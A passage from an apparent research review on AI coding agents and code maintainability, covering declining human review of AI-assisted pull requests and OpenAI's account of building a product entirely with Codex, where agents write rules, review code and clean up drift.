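The fall in human review doesn't seem to be caused by reviewers ignoring AI-written changes in particular. When the same author submitted both kinds in the same month, AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with it. Weighting the results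 by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

People who operate fleets of agents had the lowest rate, below 30%. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so their habits explain part of the difference. But the rate fell further as they automated more of their work.

Code review catches bugs and also teaches a second person what the code does, though a reviewer who approves a change without comment may learn very little. He and colleagues cite *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) for evidence that AI assistance weakens developers' understanding of the code and their sense of owning it. He and colleagues leave open how much a person needs to understand before code ships.

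None of the environments described so far includes a person who has to review the agent's changes. Their hidden tests take no longer to run on a confusing patch than on a clear one, and they check the hundredth patch as thoroughly as the first. An agent that produces twice as many changes could therefore look twice as productive in a sandbox, even if it would overwhelm the people who have to approve them in a real project.

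### A product with no human-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how Lopopolo's team at OpenAI built an internal product entirely with Codex, without any human programming. All its figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository had about a million lines of code, including documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

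These figures imply that each pull request added a net average of about 670 lines. At the reported 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer was responsible for more than 2,000 new lines a day, far more than anyone could read carefully. The team therefore made human review optional and had other agents do most of the reviewing.

#### Cleaning up every Friday

Codex copied existing patterns in the repository, including poor ones, and the code drifted from its intended design. The OpenAI engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up as output grew. In SWE-Maintain, an agent also copied its own faulty way of reading text into the next change.

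They then wrote down their preferences as rules for the agents. One rule favours shared functions over new helpers written for a single use, which would discourage patch A. Another requires agents to check the format of data rather than guess it. The team also divided the product into fixed layers, from basic data types to the user interface, and restricted which layers can depend on which. Automatic checks enforce many of these rules, and their error messages include instructions for fixing the violation.

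Separate agents now regularly search the code for departures from the rules and open small cleanup requests. Lopopolo says a person can review most of these in less than a minute. Other agents look for documentation that no longer matches the code.

The team had also tried putting all its guidance into one large file. The file left less room for the task and soon went out of date, so the engineers replaced it with about 100 lines that point to more detailed documents. This fits RepoReuse, where a short list of functions helped an agent reuse its earlier work but the full source code did not.

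OpenAI's team came to treat upkeep as regular work, whereas the evolution environments seldom require it. If the team's experience is typical, code may decay faster in an unattended sandbox run than in a well-run project. But Lopopolo gives no measurements from before and after the new rules, so it isn't clear how much decay the rules prevented.

#### Users, priorities and intended maintainers

The product had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. Engineers decided what to build next, turned users' feedback into requirements, and turned some user-reported bugs into new rules for the agents. The agents' earlier work could therefore change what the team asked for next.

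In most of the environments, researchers fix the list of requests before the run begins, so no user abandons a feature because it is too slow and no manager cancels the work halfway through. Good design partly means guessing what will change, and a fixed list tests those guesses against only one set of changes.

OpenAI's team also organised the code mainly for Codex to understand. Lopopolo accepts that it may not suit human tastes, as long as it works and future agents can maintain it. The ISO definition allows this because it refers to the intended maintainers, who here are agents. Borg and colleagues, however, assume that people must remain able to change any code by hand for the foreseeable future. The same program could meet only one of these standards. OpenAI's team hasn't reported a test in which people had to take over without Codex.

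A commentary on Martin Fowler's website, also titled *Harness Engineering*, argues that written rules and automatic checks can capture only part of what experienced developers know, and that human effort should go where it matters most. Lopopolo likewise says his team is still learning where human judgment helps most. After five months, the team also did not know how well the design of a fully agent-written product would stay coherent over years. He reports no defect rates and doesn't say whether later changes took longer than early ones.
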